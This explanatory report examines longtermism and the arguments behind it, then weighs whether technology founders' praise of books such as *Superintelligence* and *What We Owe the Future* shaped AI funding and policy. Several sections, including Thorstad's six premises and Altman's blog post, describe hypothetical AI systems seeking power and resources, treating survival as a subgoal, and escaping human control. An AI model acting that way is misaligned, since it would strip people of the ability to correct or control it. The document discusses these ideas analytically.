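# Technology executives' endorsements of longtermist books and ideas, and their effect on AI funding and policy

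## What is longtermism, and what counts as endorsing it?

Longtermism is the view that positively influencing the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. The Oxford philosopher William MacAskill proposed the name in 2017 and later settled on that definition. *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025), a collection by supporters and critics, starts from nearly the same definition. Longtermists consider effects thousands or even millions of years from now, whereas ordinary long-term planning, such as for climate change, looks decades or perhaps a century ahead.

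Since 2014, several technology founders, including Elon Musk and Sam Altman, have publicly recommended books and papers by longtermist philosophers. Over the same period, donors funded research on artificial intelligence (AI) safety, founders started companies that promised to build AI safely, and governments began to make AI policy. Whether the recommendations contributed to any of this depends partly on what the founders were recommending and how far a recommendation commits the person who makes it.

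### Four terms that people run together

Longtermism, as MacAskill defines it, holds that the long-run future is *a* key priority, while strong longtermism holds that it is *the* key priority (Centre for Effective Altruism, *Longtermism*). In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) apply the stronger claim to the most important decisions people face, such as how a society spends its money or how a graduate picks a career. They say that in those decisions, any option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future. The far future begins at a surprisingly distant date, perhaps a hundred years from now. Someone who wants nuclear waste kept safe for ten thousand years but otherwise focuses on people living today could be a longtermist in the weaker sense, though they could hardly accept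 the strong version.

Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, defined an existential risk in *Existential Risks* (2002) as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Extinction is the obvious case. His *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) added three more: humanity might stagnate for good, reach advanced technology in some hopelessly flawed form, or reach it in good shape and then ruin its prospects. He reported that people who had studied the total risk this century typically put it at 10–20 per cent, but warned that such figures rest heavily on subjective judgement.

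A person can worry about existential risk without being a longtermist. If extinction looks likely within a few decades, self-interest is reason enough to try to prevent it. A longtermist may also prefer to work on something other than existential risk, such as reforming political institutions. The economist Tyler Cowen thinks faster economic growth is one of the best ways to improve the long-run future.

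Effective altruism is both a project and a movement. In *Defining effective altruism*, MacAskill describes the project as using evidence and careful reasoning to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of resources, and then acting on the answer, which might be malaria nets or AI. Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* reports that every cause listed in the movement's 2024 survey had meaningful support, including the two lowest-ranked, mental health and climate change. Many longtermists belong to the movement, but many of its members are not longtermists.

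### The argument in three steps

The case for longtermism starts from the claim that future people count, and that their welfare matters equally whenever they live. In a newspaper essay, MacAskill asks readers to imagine that they will live every future life themselves, and then to say how much carbon dioxide they would want people to emit today. Greaves and MacAskill concede that their argument fails if future welfare is discounted even modestly just because it lies in the future. At 1.5 per cent a year, a life a thousand years away counts for about a three-millionth of a life today. They say that nearly all moral philosophers reject such discounting, while economists are split. In one survey of specialists, 38 per cent agreed with a discount rate of zero.

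The next step in the argument is that there may be a great many future people. Suppose the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, each living about a century. That makes 10¹⁶ lives, Bostrom's figure for a humanity that never leaves the planet. Greaves and MacAskill also consider space settlement and conscious computer minds, which give much larger numbers. Biological humans spread across the Milky Way would come to about 10³⁶ lives. Greaves and MacAskill weight each scenario by its probability and add the results, so the largest scenario far outweighs the others. Even a 0.01 per cent chance of settling the galaxy contributes 10³² lives. Elliott Thornley's *Summary* of the paper puts their overall estimate at 10²⁴ lives or more.

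Finally, people today must be able to make lasting changes to how that future goes. The effects of most actions may fade, but extinction is permanent, and the values of a dominant AI system might be too. Greaves and MacAskill compare the cost of such changes with that of malaria nets, which save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They estimate that spending $250 billion on strengthening health systems against pandemics would lower the chance of extinction this century by about 1 in 2.2 million. Assuming 10²⁴ future lives, that spending would save about 200 million lives per $100 in expectation.

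That result depends mostly on the assumed size of the future. Greaves and MacAskill also give a figure of 10¹⁴ lives, for a humanity that stays on Earth and lasts about as long as a typical mammal species. With that figure, the pandemic spending saves 0.018 lives per $100, slightly fewer than the nets. But they suggest that $1 billion of careful spending has at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting an AI catastrophe, which comes to 100 lives per $100 even with 10¹⁴ future lives. Figures like these make AI the obvious cause for a longtermist donor to consider, although the 1 in 100,000 chance is a judgement rather than a measurement.

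### "Astronomical Waste" in numbers

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) set out the core of this reasoning long before the word "longtermism" existed. It begins by estimating how many potential lives are lost when humanity delays settling space. The local supercluster of galaxies holds roughly 10¹³ stars, and if each could support ten billion people, there would be room for 10²³ people. Those people do not live until humanity settles the supercluster, so each second of delay loses more than ten trillion potential lives. This looks like an overwhelming case for developing technology as fast as possible.

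Bostrom then reverses the conclusion. If the usable future lasts *T* years and each year contains the same amount of good, a delay of *d* years loses a fraction *d*/*T* of the total. Lowering the probability of an existential catastrophe by *p* gains a fraction *p*. The loss equals the gain when *d* = *p* × *T*.

Bostrom says that reducing existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. If the future lasts one billion years, a delay of ten million years loses 1 per cent of it, which is as much as one percentage point of extra safety gains. Galaxies last for billions of years, so the future is longer than that and the extra safety is worth more than the delay loses. The delays people can actually bring about are much shorter. A ten-year pause loses a hundred-millionth of a billion-year future, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more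 than a millionth of one percentage point. Bostrom concludes that a utilitarian, someone who wants the greatest total well-being, should simply minimise existential risk.

This calculation implicitly assumes that a humanity that survives one danger goes on to enjoy the whole billion years. If civilisation instead faced a 0.1 per cent risk of extinction every year for ever, its expected future would be only about a thousand years, and cutting extinction risk now by one percentage point would be worth a delay of ten years. The philosopher David Thorstad raises this kind of objection in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2024), which identifies three common errors in the calculations and argues that correcting them may lower the value of risk reduction enough to threaten the case for it. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to his work, calls the issues important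 but says the argument ultimately fails. The billion-year figure depends on a forecast that the danger is concentrated in the near future and falls away afterwards.

The phrase "astronomical waste" in the title of Bostrom's paper also causes confusion. Bostrom uses it for the value lost through delay, but later writers typically use it for the value lost through extinction, according to a forum entry on the term. Praise for the paper doesn't show which conclusion a reader drew from it, since the first half could lead someone to favor faster rocket development and the second half slower AI development.

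### The main objection

Critics object that longtermists give up certain benefits for a tiny chance of an enormous one, and that nobody can predict effects so far ahead. Greaves and MacAskill illustrate the first objection with a choice between saving a thousand lives for sure and taking a one in a trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble is a thousand times better in expectation, but it will almost certainly save no one, and the thousand people will die. They reply that the real probabilities are not that small. People wear seat belts against a risk of about one in a million on a 500-mile drive, they argue, and a society that spends $1 billion on AI safety gets better odds than that. On the second objection, they think money for AI safety is more likely to make AI safer than to backfire, which is all an argument from expected value needs.

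The reply gets weaker as the donation gets smaller. If $10 billion cuts extinction risk by 1 in 100,000, a gift of $10,000 cuts it by one in 100 billion, and Greaves and MacAskill admit that few everyday decisions depend on odds that small. At the same rate, a founder who gives $100 million cuts the risk by one in ten million, so this part of the objection applies less to the very rich than to anyone else. The estimates are uncertain at every scale. A sceptic who expects 10¹⁴ future lives, puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.001 per cent and thinks $1 billion would remove 0.001 per cent of that risk would expect to save only 0.001 lives per $100, well below the figure for malaria nets. Greaves and MacAskill call that combination of beliefs unreasonable, but they also list the cost-effectiveness figures among the weakest points of their case.

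### The works that executives have praised

"Astronomical Waste" is an academic paper. The other three works that matter here are books, and they argue for rather different things.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argues that people could lose control of a superintelligence, a machine intellect that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Power and resources help with almost any goal, so a system with the wrong goal would have reason to acquire them even if doing so harmed people.

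*The Precipice* (2020), by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, is about existential risk in general. Ord argues that new technologies have made humanity the main danger to itself, and that protecting its long-run potential is one of the most important tasks today.

MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) argues for longtermism by name to a general audience. It covers war between great powers, engineered pandemics, climate change and the moral example of the movement to abolish slavery, among other subjects. MacAskill also worries that technology will advance too slowly, and puts the risk of prolonged stagnation at around one in three. That concern could appeal to an executive who wants faster innovation. In a critical review, *On MacAskill's What We Owe the Future, Part 1*, Schliesser (2022) observes that MacAskill wrote the book quite openly to help build a movement. Praise from famous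 readers helps a book with that aim in a way it would not help a journal article.

### Fearing AI without being a longtermist

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, lays out a leading version of the argument behind *Superintelligence*, which he takes from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. It has six premises:

1. Powerful AI systems that act on their own plans will become possible and affordable.
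2. People will have strong incentives to build them.
3. Systems with the right goals will be much harder to build than systems with wrong goals that still look attractive to use.
4. Some of the systems with wrong goals will seek power over people.
5. The problem will grow until humanity has lost control entirely.
6. That loss would be an existential catastrophe.

The first five are predictions about machines and the people who build them, and only the sixth involves a value judgement. Thorstad notes that a philosopher could reject it, for example by denying that adding happy people makes the world better. That philosopher would presumably still object to extinction because it would kill people alive today. With about eight billion people alive, one percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 80 million expected deaths, not counting future people.

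Bostrom wrote in 2003 that if only people now alive matter, sudden extinction would be a disaster on the scale of world poverty or disease, because each person would lose about 40 years of life on average. Preventing it would be very important, but not so important that it crowds out everything else. He added that some people alive today might survive long enough to benefit from radically better technology, including treatments for ageing. Someone who cares only about the living therefore has a reason to hurry, and must weigh the risk of catastrophe against the risk of dying of old age first. A utilitarian who counts all future people should choose safety over speed whenever the two conflict. An executive who warns that AI could kill everyone, and builds it quickly anyway, may therefore be consistent, because he may not be a longtermist.

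Someone can also accept longtermism without accepting the argument about AI. Thorstad disputes the usual case for the third and fourth premises, which rests on the idea that power helps with almost any goal. He says that money would help him with many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank to get it, because he has other values too. In his view, defenders of the argument have shown at most that power would be useful to an AI system, not that the system would pursue power to the point of disempowering humanity. A longtermist who agreed with him could put all their money into preventing pandemics.

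Warning about AI or donating to AI safety research is therefore poor evidence of longtermism. Better evidence would be an executive's statement that they did so for future generations, or their willingness to leave people alive today worse off to benefit people far in the future.

### A scale of commitment

Public support also varies in how much it commits the supporter to. The steps below run roughly from cheap to expensive.

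| Step | What the executive does | What it costs | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Worth reading" | Recommends a work in public | Almost nothing | Whether they agree with it, or finished it |
| "I agree" | Says that its view is right | Some reputation, if the view is unpopular | Which of its claims they mean |
| Signature | Signs a statement that others drafted | Reputation, perhaps friction with colleagues | Whether they share the drafters' reasons |
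| Gift | Gives money and gets no financial return | The money | Whether the work prompted the gift |
| Running a company by the idea | Lets it decide what to build, delay or refuse | Revenue, speed or control | Whether business interests pointed the same way |

Only the first two steps count as endorsements here, meaning public statements that a work is worth reading or that its view is right. Signatures need separate treatment because a signatory accepts someone else's wording. Thorstad cites two statements from 2023, one from the Center for AI Safety and one from the Future of Life Institute, in which leading AI researchers called for more attention to existential risk. As the six premises show, a person can sign such a call without having any view on people who will live a million years from now.

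Investments are hard to place on this scale. An investor in an AI company may hope to make it safer but also expects a return, so the amount invested is weak evidence of conviction. People also don't have to go through the steps in order. A donor can give for years without praising a book, and a founder who praises one may never donate.

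## Which technology founders have praised longtermist writing, and what did they say?

Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Bill Gates have all recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and Musk later praised MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*. Two former technology executives, Emmett Shear and Yishan Wong, have since praised a much bleaker book, Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which argues that the race to build smarter-than-human machines will end in human extinction. None of these statements went beyond the two lowest levels on the scale of commitment.

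| Person | Work | Date | Words | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | *Superintelligence* | 3 August 2014 | "Worth reading" | "Worth reading", plus a warning of his own |
| Sam Altman | *Superintelligence* | February 2015 | "the best thing I've seen on this topic" | "I agree", about the danger |
| Bill Gates | *Superintelligence* | 29 March 2015 | "highly recommend" | "Worth reading" |
| Bill Gates | *Superintelligence* | June 2016 | Named it as one of two books to read on AI | "Worth reading" |
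| Elon Musk | "Astronomical Waste" | 24 May 2022 | None of his own (a retweet) | "Worth reading" at most |
| Elon Musk | *What We Owe the Future* | 2 August 2022 | "a close match for my philosophy" | "I agree" |
| Emmett Shear | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | 2025 | "plain and easy to follow" | "I agree", about the danger |
| Yishan Wong | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | 2025 | "the best no-nonsense, simple explanation" | "Worth reading" |

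### Praise for *Superintelligence*

Musk posted about *Superintelligence* in 2014, shortly after it came out. He wrote, "Worth reading Superintelligence by Bostrom," and added, "We need to be super careful with AI. Potentially more dangerous than nukes." In a second post that day, he hoped that humans were not "just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence" but thought this was "increasingly probable". A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over control. Pasick quoted both posts in *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes* and mentioned that Musk had also endorsed *Our Final Invention*, James Barrat's book on the same danger. Neither post mentions future generations, and both are consistent with concern only for people alive at the time.

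Gates spoke publicly about the danger before he named the book. In an interview of 21 January 2015, excerpted in the forum post *Bill Gates*, he listed machines whose goals conflict with human ones among the problems "very worthy of study and time". He put himself closer to Musk than to Google, but said he was "certainly not in the camp that believes we ought to stop things" or slow them down.

Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, published *Machine intelligence, part 1* on his blog the next month. He called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus was more certain to emerge but unlikely to kill everyone. In a parenthetical remark, he called Bostrom's book "excellent" and "the best thing I've seen on this topic".

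The rest of the post follows Bostrom's reasoning closely. Altman wrote that a machine wouldn't need to be evil to kill everyone, just as people wash their hands without wishing bacteria any ill, since most goals could use resources that people are using now. He expected survival to be a useful subgoal for many programs, whatever their purpose, and recalled from Stanford's AI lab that programs often reached their targets in ways nobody had predicted. He seems to have agreed with the book about the danger.

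Altman's reason for resisting human extinction was a survival instinct, though, rather than the longtermist concern for all the lives that extinction would prevent. He wrote that if humans stop being the fittest species and disappear, evolution is in a sense only doing its job. He still wanted people to resist, because he was himself "programmed to survive and reproduce".

Gates recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on 29 March 2015 at the Boao Forum for Asia, a conference in China, where Robin Li, who runs the Chinese search company Baidu, interviewed him and Musk together. Musk compared AI to nuclear research, where releasing energy is easy and containing it safely is hard, and said that people should put "vastly more effort" into making AI safe than into advancing it. Gates said that he saw the risk the same way and would "highly recommend" the book, according to the Centre for the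 Study of Existential Risk's *Bill Gates and Elon Musk on the "Huge Challenge" of Artificial Intelligence* (2015). In a report published the same day, *Tech tycoons' take on innovation in BFA*, Liu (2015) also describes Gates agreeing with Musk and then mentioning the book. Weintraub posted a recording in *Baidu CEO Robin Li interviews Bill Gates and Elon Musk*, and Gates's remarks on AI start at about 19 minutes and 20 seconds, according to Emerj's *Bill Gates on Artificial Intelligence*.

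Gates named the book while agreeing with Musk, so his praise isn't quite independent of Musk's. He was also impatient with people who dismissed the concern, asking, "How can they not see what a huge challenge this is?" (Tegmark, 2015, *Gates & Musk discuss AI*). Max Tegmark co-founded the Future of Life Institute, and Gates called its new AI safety research programme, paid for largely by Musk, "absolutely fantastic". The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, Bostrom's employer, also passed the recommendation on to its readers.

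Gates repeated the advice at the Code Conference in June 2016, according to the World Economic Forum's *Bill Gates* (2016). This time he paired *Superintelligence* with *The Master Algorithm*, Pedro Domingos's popular introduction to machine learning, and called AI "the most exciting thing going on". He evidently saw no contradiction between recommending Bostrom's book and being enthusiastic about AI.

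### MacAskill's messages to Musk

Musk's later endorsements date from 2022. By then he and MacAskill had already been in touch, and about something other than philosophy.

On 29 March that year, while Musk was buying Twitter shares and criticising the company's moderation policies, MacAskill texted him. He mentioned a poll Musk had run on free speech, then wrote that his collaborator Sam Bankman-Fried had been thinking about buying Twitter and "making it better for the world", Forkast reported. Bankman-Fried ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and MacAskill advised his philanthropic fund.

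Musk replied by asking whether Bankman-Fried had "huge amounts of money". According to Bove (2022), in *Elon Musk seems to have ghosted an offer*, MacAskill put Bankman-Fried's fortune at about $24 billion and said he could contribute $1 billion to $3 billion easily, $3 billion to $8 billion possibly, and up to $15 billion with outside financing. "That's a start," Musk wrote, and asked whether MacAskill vouched for him. MacAskill did, citing Bankman-Fried's dedication to "making the long-term future of humanity go well".

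A month later Michael Grimes, a banker at Morgan Stanley, recommended Bankman-Fried again. Musk agreed to meet "so long as I don't have to have a laborious blockchain debate", and asked whether Bankman-Fried really had $3 billion readily available. The partnership never happened, and accounts of how it ended differ. Going by the court papers, Bove thought Musk had more or less ignored the offer. Axios' *Inside Sam Bankman-Fried's flirtation with Elon Musk and Twitter* (2022) describes a phone call between the two men, after which Bankman-Fried backed off. According to Semafor's *Sam Bankman-Fried, Elon, and a secret text*, Musk texted him on 5 May, inviting him to keep his $100 million stake in Twitter once the company went private. After FTX failed that November, Musk said his "bullshit meter was redlining" when they met.

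In *Personal reflections on FTX*, a forum post from April 2024, MacAskill wrote that Bankman-Fried saw Twitter as a good investment that would make more money to give away, rather than as a way of spending it. Even before Musk took an interest, Bankman-Fried had told MacAskill that Twitter earned less than it could. MacAskill had instead emphasized improving Twitter for the world when he put the idea to Musk, though the two motives may both have been real.

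Effective altruists had argued over the episode long before that, in the forum thread *Will MacAskill's role in connecting SBF to Elon Musk*. Some considered it an ordinary introduction between two acquaintances. Others replied that MacAskill had quoted sums and vouched for Bankman-Fried's character, and that nobody in the movement knew anything about running a social network. One critic partly changed their mind after realising that if Twitter made money as an investment, any good done by improving it would cost almost nothing.

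A court released the messages in late September 2022, during Twitter's lawsuit to make Musk complete the purchase. Readers who saw Musk praise MacAskill's book in August could not have known that the two had corresponded four months earlier. Bove's account of the messages does not mention the book, so they are no evidence that MacAskill asked for the praise or that Musk owed him a favour. They do show that Musk already knew of MacAskill when he praised the book. MacAskill offered devotion to the long-term future as a character reference, presumably because he expected it to matter to Musk.

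### A retweet and a "close match"

On 24 May 2022 Musk retweeted a post that linked to Bostrom's paper "Astronomical Waste" and called it "Likely the most important paper ever written". Many people have since attributed that line to Musk, but Salon's *How Elon Musk sees the future* (2022) makes clear that another user wrote it. Musk's retweet added no words of his own. Readers could easily get the wrong impression from The Nightly's *The techno-futuristic philosophy behind Elon Musk's mania* (2025), a reprinted New York Times article, which says Musk reposted the link "with this line".

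The writer in Salon, a longtermist turned fierce critic, concedes that not every retweet is an endorsement but thinks Musk's was. The writer argues that Musk and Bostrom both favour settling space and enhancing human brains, and that both worry about superintelligent machines and about who is having children. The writer concludes that Musk's decisions make most sense if he is a longtermist like Bostrom.

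Musk gave $5,000 to the Mars Society in 2001 and started SpaceX in 2002, a year before Bostrom published "Astronomical Waste". Robert Zubrin, the engineer who founded the society, had already written the book *The Case for Mars*. Musk was already spending money on his space ambitions, so they can't have come from the paper, though it may have given him a grander justification for them.

On 2 August, Musk (2022) shared MacAskill's April post announcing *What We Owe the Future* and wrote, "Worth reading. This is a close match for my philosophy." The post gave MacAskill's usual one-sentence definition of longtermism. Benzinga's *Elon Musk Says This Upcoming Book Is 'Close Match' For His Philosophy* noted that the book had not yet been published. Musk may have read an advance copy, or he may have been responding to the definition in the post. Either way, his is the only statement in the table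 that endorses a moral view about the future, in this case the weaker form of longtermism.

### How close is the match?

Musk and MacAskill agree that preventing human extinction should be among humanity's main concerns. Musk often talks about existential threats, and MacAskill devotes much of his book to them.

Musk and MacAskill also both worry about falling birth rates. Musk has said that population collapse could bring down civilisation, and that if there aren't enough people for Earth, there "definitely won't" be enough for Mars. MacAskill worries that fewer people means fewer researchers, and so a greater risk of long stagnation. On the day he retweeted "Astronomical Waste", Musk also complained that the richer people are, the fewer children they have, which is a different worry from MacAskill's about the number of researchers. The critic in Salon connects Musk's complaint with Bostrom's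 2002 paper on existential risks, which listed among the dangers "dysgenic pressures", the possibility that less intellectually gifted people will outbreed the rest. The critic acknowledges that Musk himself has not talked about less desirable people.

A third point of agreement is space settlement, at least as a goal. MacAskill thinks a civilisation that reached other stars could last far longer and hold far more people. Musk wants a million people on Mars by 2050 and calls the settlement "life insurance of life collectively". He told the podcaster Joe Rogan in February 2025 that "we have to see this as a race against time".

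Longtermism makes it harder to justify Musk's hurry to settle Mars. One reason he gives for leaving Earth is that the expanding sun will eventually burn it up. If the planet has another billion years, waiting a century would use up one ten-millionth of the time available. Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" also puts safety before speed. Musk could answer that a Mars colony is a safety measure because it protects against disasters that might strike Earth much sooner, but it would then be one option among several. An essay on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog describes spending a few billion dollars on reducing existential risk as reasonable, but questions whether Mars is the best way to do it, since people could also build refuges on Earth.

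MacAskill and Musk differ most over why the future matters. MacAskill cares about it because future people's lives can go well or badly. In a 2022 TED interview, Musk described his "driving philosophy" as expanding "the scope and scale of consciousness", both biological and digital, to understand the universe better. If understanding is the goal, happy lives are mainly a means to it, and the minds that do the understanding needn't be human.

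Musk may by now have accepted that last implication, though in 2014 he hoped that humanity was not just a boot loader. The critical review *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* describes him as fairly unconcerned about human survival, so long as the machines are conscious and intelligent. If this opponent's summary is right, his lack of concern would be hard to reconcile with MacAskill's book, which treats human extinction as one of the worst things that could happen. Valuing digital minds would not by itself separate him from MacAskill, who also thinks they matter morally.

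MacAskill and Musk also treat people alive today very differently. MacAskill's thought experiment, which involves imagining living every future life oneself, demands a great deal of empathy. In 2025, after joining the Trump administration to cut federal spending, Musk boasted of "feeding USAID into the wood chipper", referring to the American foreign aid agency. That February he told Joe Rogan that "the fundamental weakness of Western civilisation is empathy", though he added that empathy is good if people think it through. A strong longtermist might defend moving money from aid to preventing extinction, but Musk defended the cuts as a way to remove waste and fraud.

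Musk's giving has drawn similar criticism. According to an essay in The Conversation, the head of the World Food Programme asked him and Jeff Bezos in 2021 for $6 billion, which the agency said would save 42 million people from starvation. Musk offered to pay if the United Nations could prove that the sum would end world hunger. He appears never to have given the agency the money, although he soon gave a similar amount to his own foundation. The essay also questions his claim that self-driving cars are a moral necessity, since better public transport and safety laws would also save lives. These are good reasons to doubt that Musk is an effective altruist, because effective altruists are supposed to compare alternatives. They are weaker evidence about longtermism, since many longtermists would also turn down a request for famine relief.

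Musk's phrase "close match" therefore seems fair for the dangers he and MacAskill worry about, but it seems to overstate their agreement on moral theory. A 2022 New Statesman essay quoted the phrase as a sign that powerful people were "seizing on" MacAskill's world-view, and also warned against confusing longtermism with long-term thinking. Musk's record is better evidence of long-term thinking than of longtermism. When a journalist asked Bostrom about his own influence in 2025, he took no credit for Musk's outlook and said his impression was that Musk "is not a follower of any one particular school of thought".

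### Fewer builders among the admirers

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, drew praise from the economist Ben Bernanke and the actor Stephen Fry, but from few people who build technology. Emmett Shear, who co-founded the video site Twitch and ran OpenAI for a few days in November 2023, wrote that the book explains clearly why the current path to more powerful AI is "extremely dangerous". Yishan Wong, who used to run Reddit, called it the best simple explanation of the problem that he had read.

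None of the endorsers on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* runs a leading AI company, probably because the head of one could not agree with Yudkowsky and Soares without condemning the company's own product. *Superintelligence* left room for someone to build superintelligent AI carefully, so Altman could praise it in February 2015 and help found OpenAI that December. Musk had also admired longtermist writing, but Soares and Yudkowsky accuse him of playing down real risks, according to a review in the San Francisco Chronicle. Readers can accept their book's argument without being longtermists, because the deaths it predicts include their own.

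### Founders who rejected the ideas

Mark Zuckerberg, the founder of Facebook, disagreed with Musk about how likely an AI disaster was. By April 2016 he had called Musk's fears "hysterical". "Some people fearmonger about how A.I. is a huge danger," he said, but such a disaster seemed far-fetched to him and "much less likely" than one caused by disease or violence. He thought machines would always serve people "unless we really mess something up", and he pointed to an AI system that he said could diagnose skin cancer from a phone as accurately as the best dermatologist. When a New York Times reporter asked for a response, Musk wrote to an aide that every powerful technology is "a double-edged sword". Neither man mentioned future generations, and Zuckerberg's objections were compatible with MacAskill's moral case.

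Marc Andreessen, who co-founded the browser company Netscape and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, objected to longtermist thinking as a whole. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published in October 2023, he listed "existential risk" first among the slogans he blamed for a long campaign against technology. He wrote that slowing AI down would cause deaths that AI could have prevented, and he called such deaths "a form of murder". The first half of "Astronomical Waste" also argues that delaying technology loses lives, but Andreessen was writing about people who already exist.

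Andreessen also thinks the Earth has too few people. He would like to see 50 billion or more, and many more once humanity settles other planets. He therefore shares two of the three views on which Musk and MacAskill agree, and rejects only the one about extinction. Musk's remarks about Mars and birth rates are weak evidence that he is a longtermist, since Andreessen, one of the movement's loudest opponents, says much the same.

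Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and was an early donor to Yudkowsky's institute, fears the response to technological risk more than the risk itself. In the autumn of 2025 he gave four private lectures in San Francisco about the Antichrist. The Washington Post heard recordings in which he suggested that in this century the Antichrist would be "a luddite who wants to stop all science", and gave Yudkowsky and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg as examples. Thiel doesn't deny that technology could end in catastrophe, but he expects frightened people to accept a world government that promises safety and then halts progress for good. Bostrom's definition of existential risk includes permanent stagnation, so a longtermist could make the same objection.

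## How could praise from a founder change funding or policy, and what would prove that it had?

A book can affect AI funding or policy through a founder in two ways. It can change what the founder does, or the founder can praise it and so change what other people do. If Musk read *Superintelligence*, became worried and gave money as a result, the book affected funding, though his post about it may have had no effect. The post would have had its own effect if it led a stranger to buy the book and leave banking to work on AI safety, even if Musk was already worried and learned nothing from the book.

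### Readers and the press

The simplest way a founder's praise could have an effect is by leading people to buy the book. The best evidence of how large this effect can be comes from Oprah Winfrey's television book club. Garthwaite (2014), in *Demand Spillovers, Combative Advertising, and Celebrity Endorsements*, studied 25 of her picks, using records that cover about three-quarters of American book sales. Sales of a book rose by roughly 6,000 per cent in the week after she announced it, and were still about 390 per cent higher half a year later. Other books by the same writers sold about 53 per cent more in the first week. That increase had nearly doubled by the twelfth week, probably because new readers had finished the first book and wanted another.

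Winfrey makes a good test because publishers had no control over which books she picked or when she announced them. Companies normally time their advertising according to sales, so a rise in sales after an advertisement may have other causes. The *Today* show's smaller book club tended to pick recent books, and Garthwaite found that their sales were already up before the show selected them. Musk's post about *Superintelligence* on 3 August 2014 raises a similar problem because it came shortly after the book's launch, so the sales that followed can't all be credited to him.

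Garthwaite found no sign that Winfrey increased total book sales. Romances, mysteries and action novels lost buyers to her picks. Total sales of adult fiction may have fallen, perhaps because her picks were longer and harder to read.

If a founder's praise brought in readers, weekly sales should jump within days, and journalists should write about the book because of the praise. The financial news site Benzinga wrote about *What We Owe the Future* because of Musk's "close match" post. But many people buy books they never finish, and very few readers of a book about AI go on to fund research or draft a law.

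### Donors and investors

Wealthy people rarely have time to judge AI research, so they may rely on a successful engineer's opinion. If they do, donors with no previous connection to the field should appear soon after the praise, and their emails or grant memos should mention the founder. Some of their money might come from other causes, much as readers who followed Oprah Winfrey's book recommendations mostly switched from other books. A donor who moves $1 million from preventing pandemics to AI safety has not increased total spending on existential risk.

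Musk can move money quickly when he talks about cryptocurrencies. The economist Lennart Ante measured this with an event study, a method he explained on a University of Oxford law faculty blog (2021). An event study compares an asset's return just after an unexpected event with its historical average, and the difference is the "abnormal return". If a coin usually gains 0.1 per cent in an hour but gains 5.1 per cent in the hour after a post, the abnormal return is 5 percentage points.

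Ante's early study covered six events, and Blockchain Research Lab's *The Musk Effect* (2021) singles out two that seemed to be independent actions rather than reactions to news. When Musk changed his Twitter description to "#bitcoin", Bitcoin's abnormal return reached 13.19 per cent within an hour and peaked at 18.99 per cent over seven hours. When he posted "One word: Doge", Dogecoin's abnormal return reached 8.17 per cent within five minutes and 17.31 per cent within an hour. Musk admitted that the second post was a joke. Ante's *The "Musk Effect" in cryptocurrency markets* (2022) reports that he later collected 47 of Musk's posts for the journal version, *How Elon Musk's Twitter activity moves cryptocurrency markets* (2023).

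These results are convincing because very little else affects a coin's price in five minutes. A research grant can take months or years to arrange, and many other things could influence it in that time. Somebody who buys Dogecoin also needs only to expect that other people will buy it, and can sell the same afternoon, whereas a donor never gets the money back. The studies show that many people are watching Musk and will act on his posts at once, but they provide very little evidence about whether he can persuade anyone to fund a research institute.

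### Researchers and recruits

A young computer scientist who worries about superintelligence may keep quiet if colleagues consider the subject science fiction. The concern is easier to raise once Bill Gates has told a conference audience to read about it. If praise had this effect, there should be researchers who held the concern for years but started publishing on it only after the praise, and who ideally explained why in letters or emails from the time. Publication dates alone would not prove this, because machine learning was also improving, which may have made the danger look nearer. Association with a founder could also put off researchers who disliked him.

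Praise may also affect who wants to work for the founder. The University of Notre Dame's *Study examines bathroom bill to reveal implications of CEO sociopolitical activism* describes research on companies' reactions to North Carolina's 2016 "bathroom bill", which rolled back protections against discrimination for LGBTQ people. When a chief executive took a public position, employees who agreed became more committed to the company, and those who disagreed became less committed. The study covers existing staff, not hiring, but applicants could plausibly respond the same way. A company whose head praises *Superintelligence* might then attract people who already feared AI, without the praise having changed anybody's mind. Application letters and staff surveys could provide evidence of this.

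### Voters and officials

Founders could influence policy by persuading voters or by talking to officials directly. *Assessing the Impact of CEO Activism* (Chatterji and Toffel, 2019) reports experiments on whether chief executives can change public opinion. Apple's Tim Cook had criticised an Indiana "religious freedom" law, which opponents said would let businesses turn away gay customers. The researchers asked nearly 3,400 Americans whether they supported the law. Some answered straight away, while others first read that the law might allow discrimination, a concern the researchers attributed to Cook, the head of an Indiana company, the mayor of Indianapolis or nobody.

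The World Economic Forum's *What happened when Apple CEO Tim Cook stood up for gay rights?* (2016) reports that about half of those who answered straight away supported the law, compared with 40 per cent of those who had read about the concern. Mentioning Cook made no difference. In an op-ed that Corporate Sustainability reposted, Chatterji and Toffel nevertheless took the result as some evidence that prominent executives can shape opinion, since a statement attributed to Cook had as much effect as one attributed to the mayor. That seems to give Cook too much credit. An unattributed statement had just as much effect, so people seem to have responded to the argument rather than to who made it.

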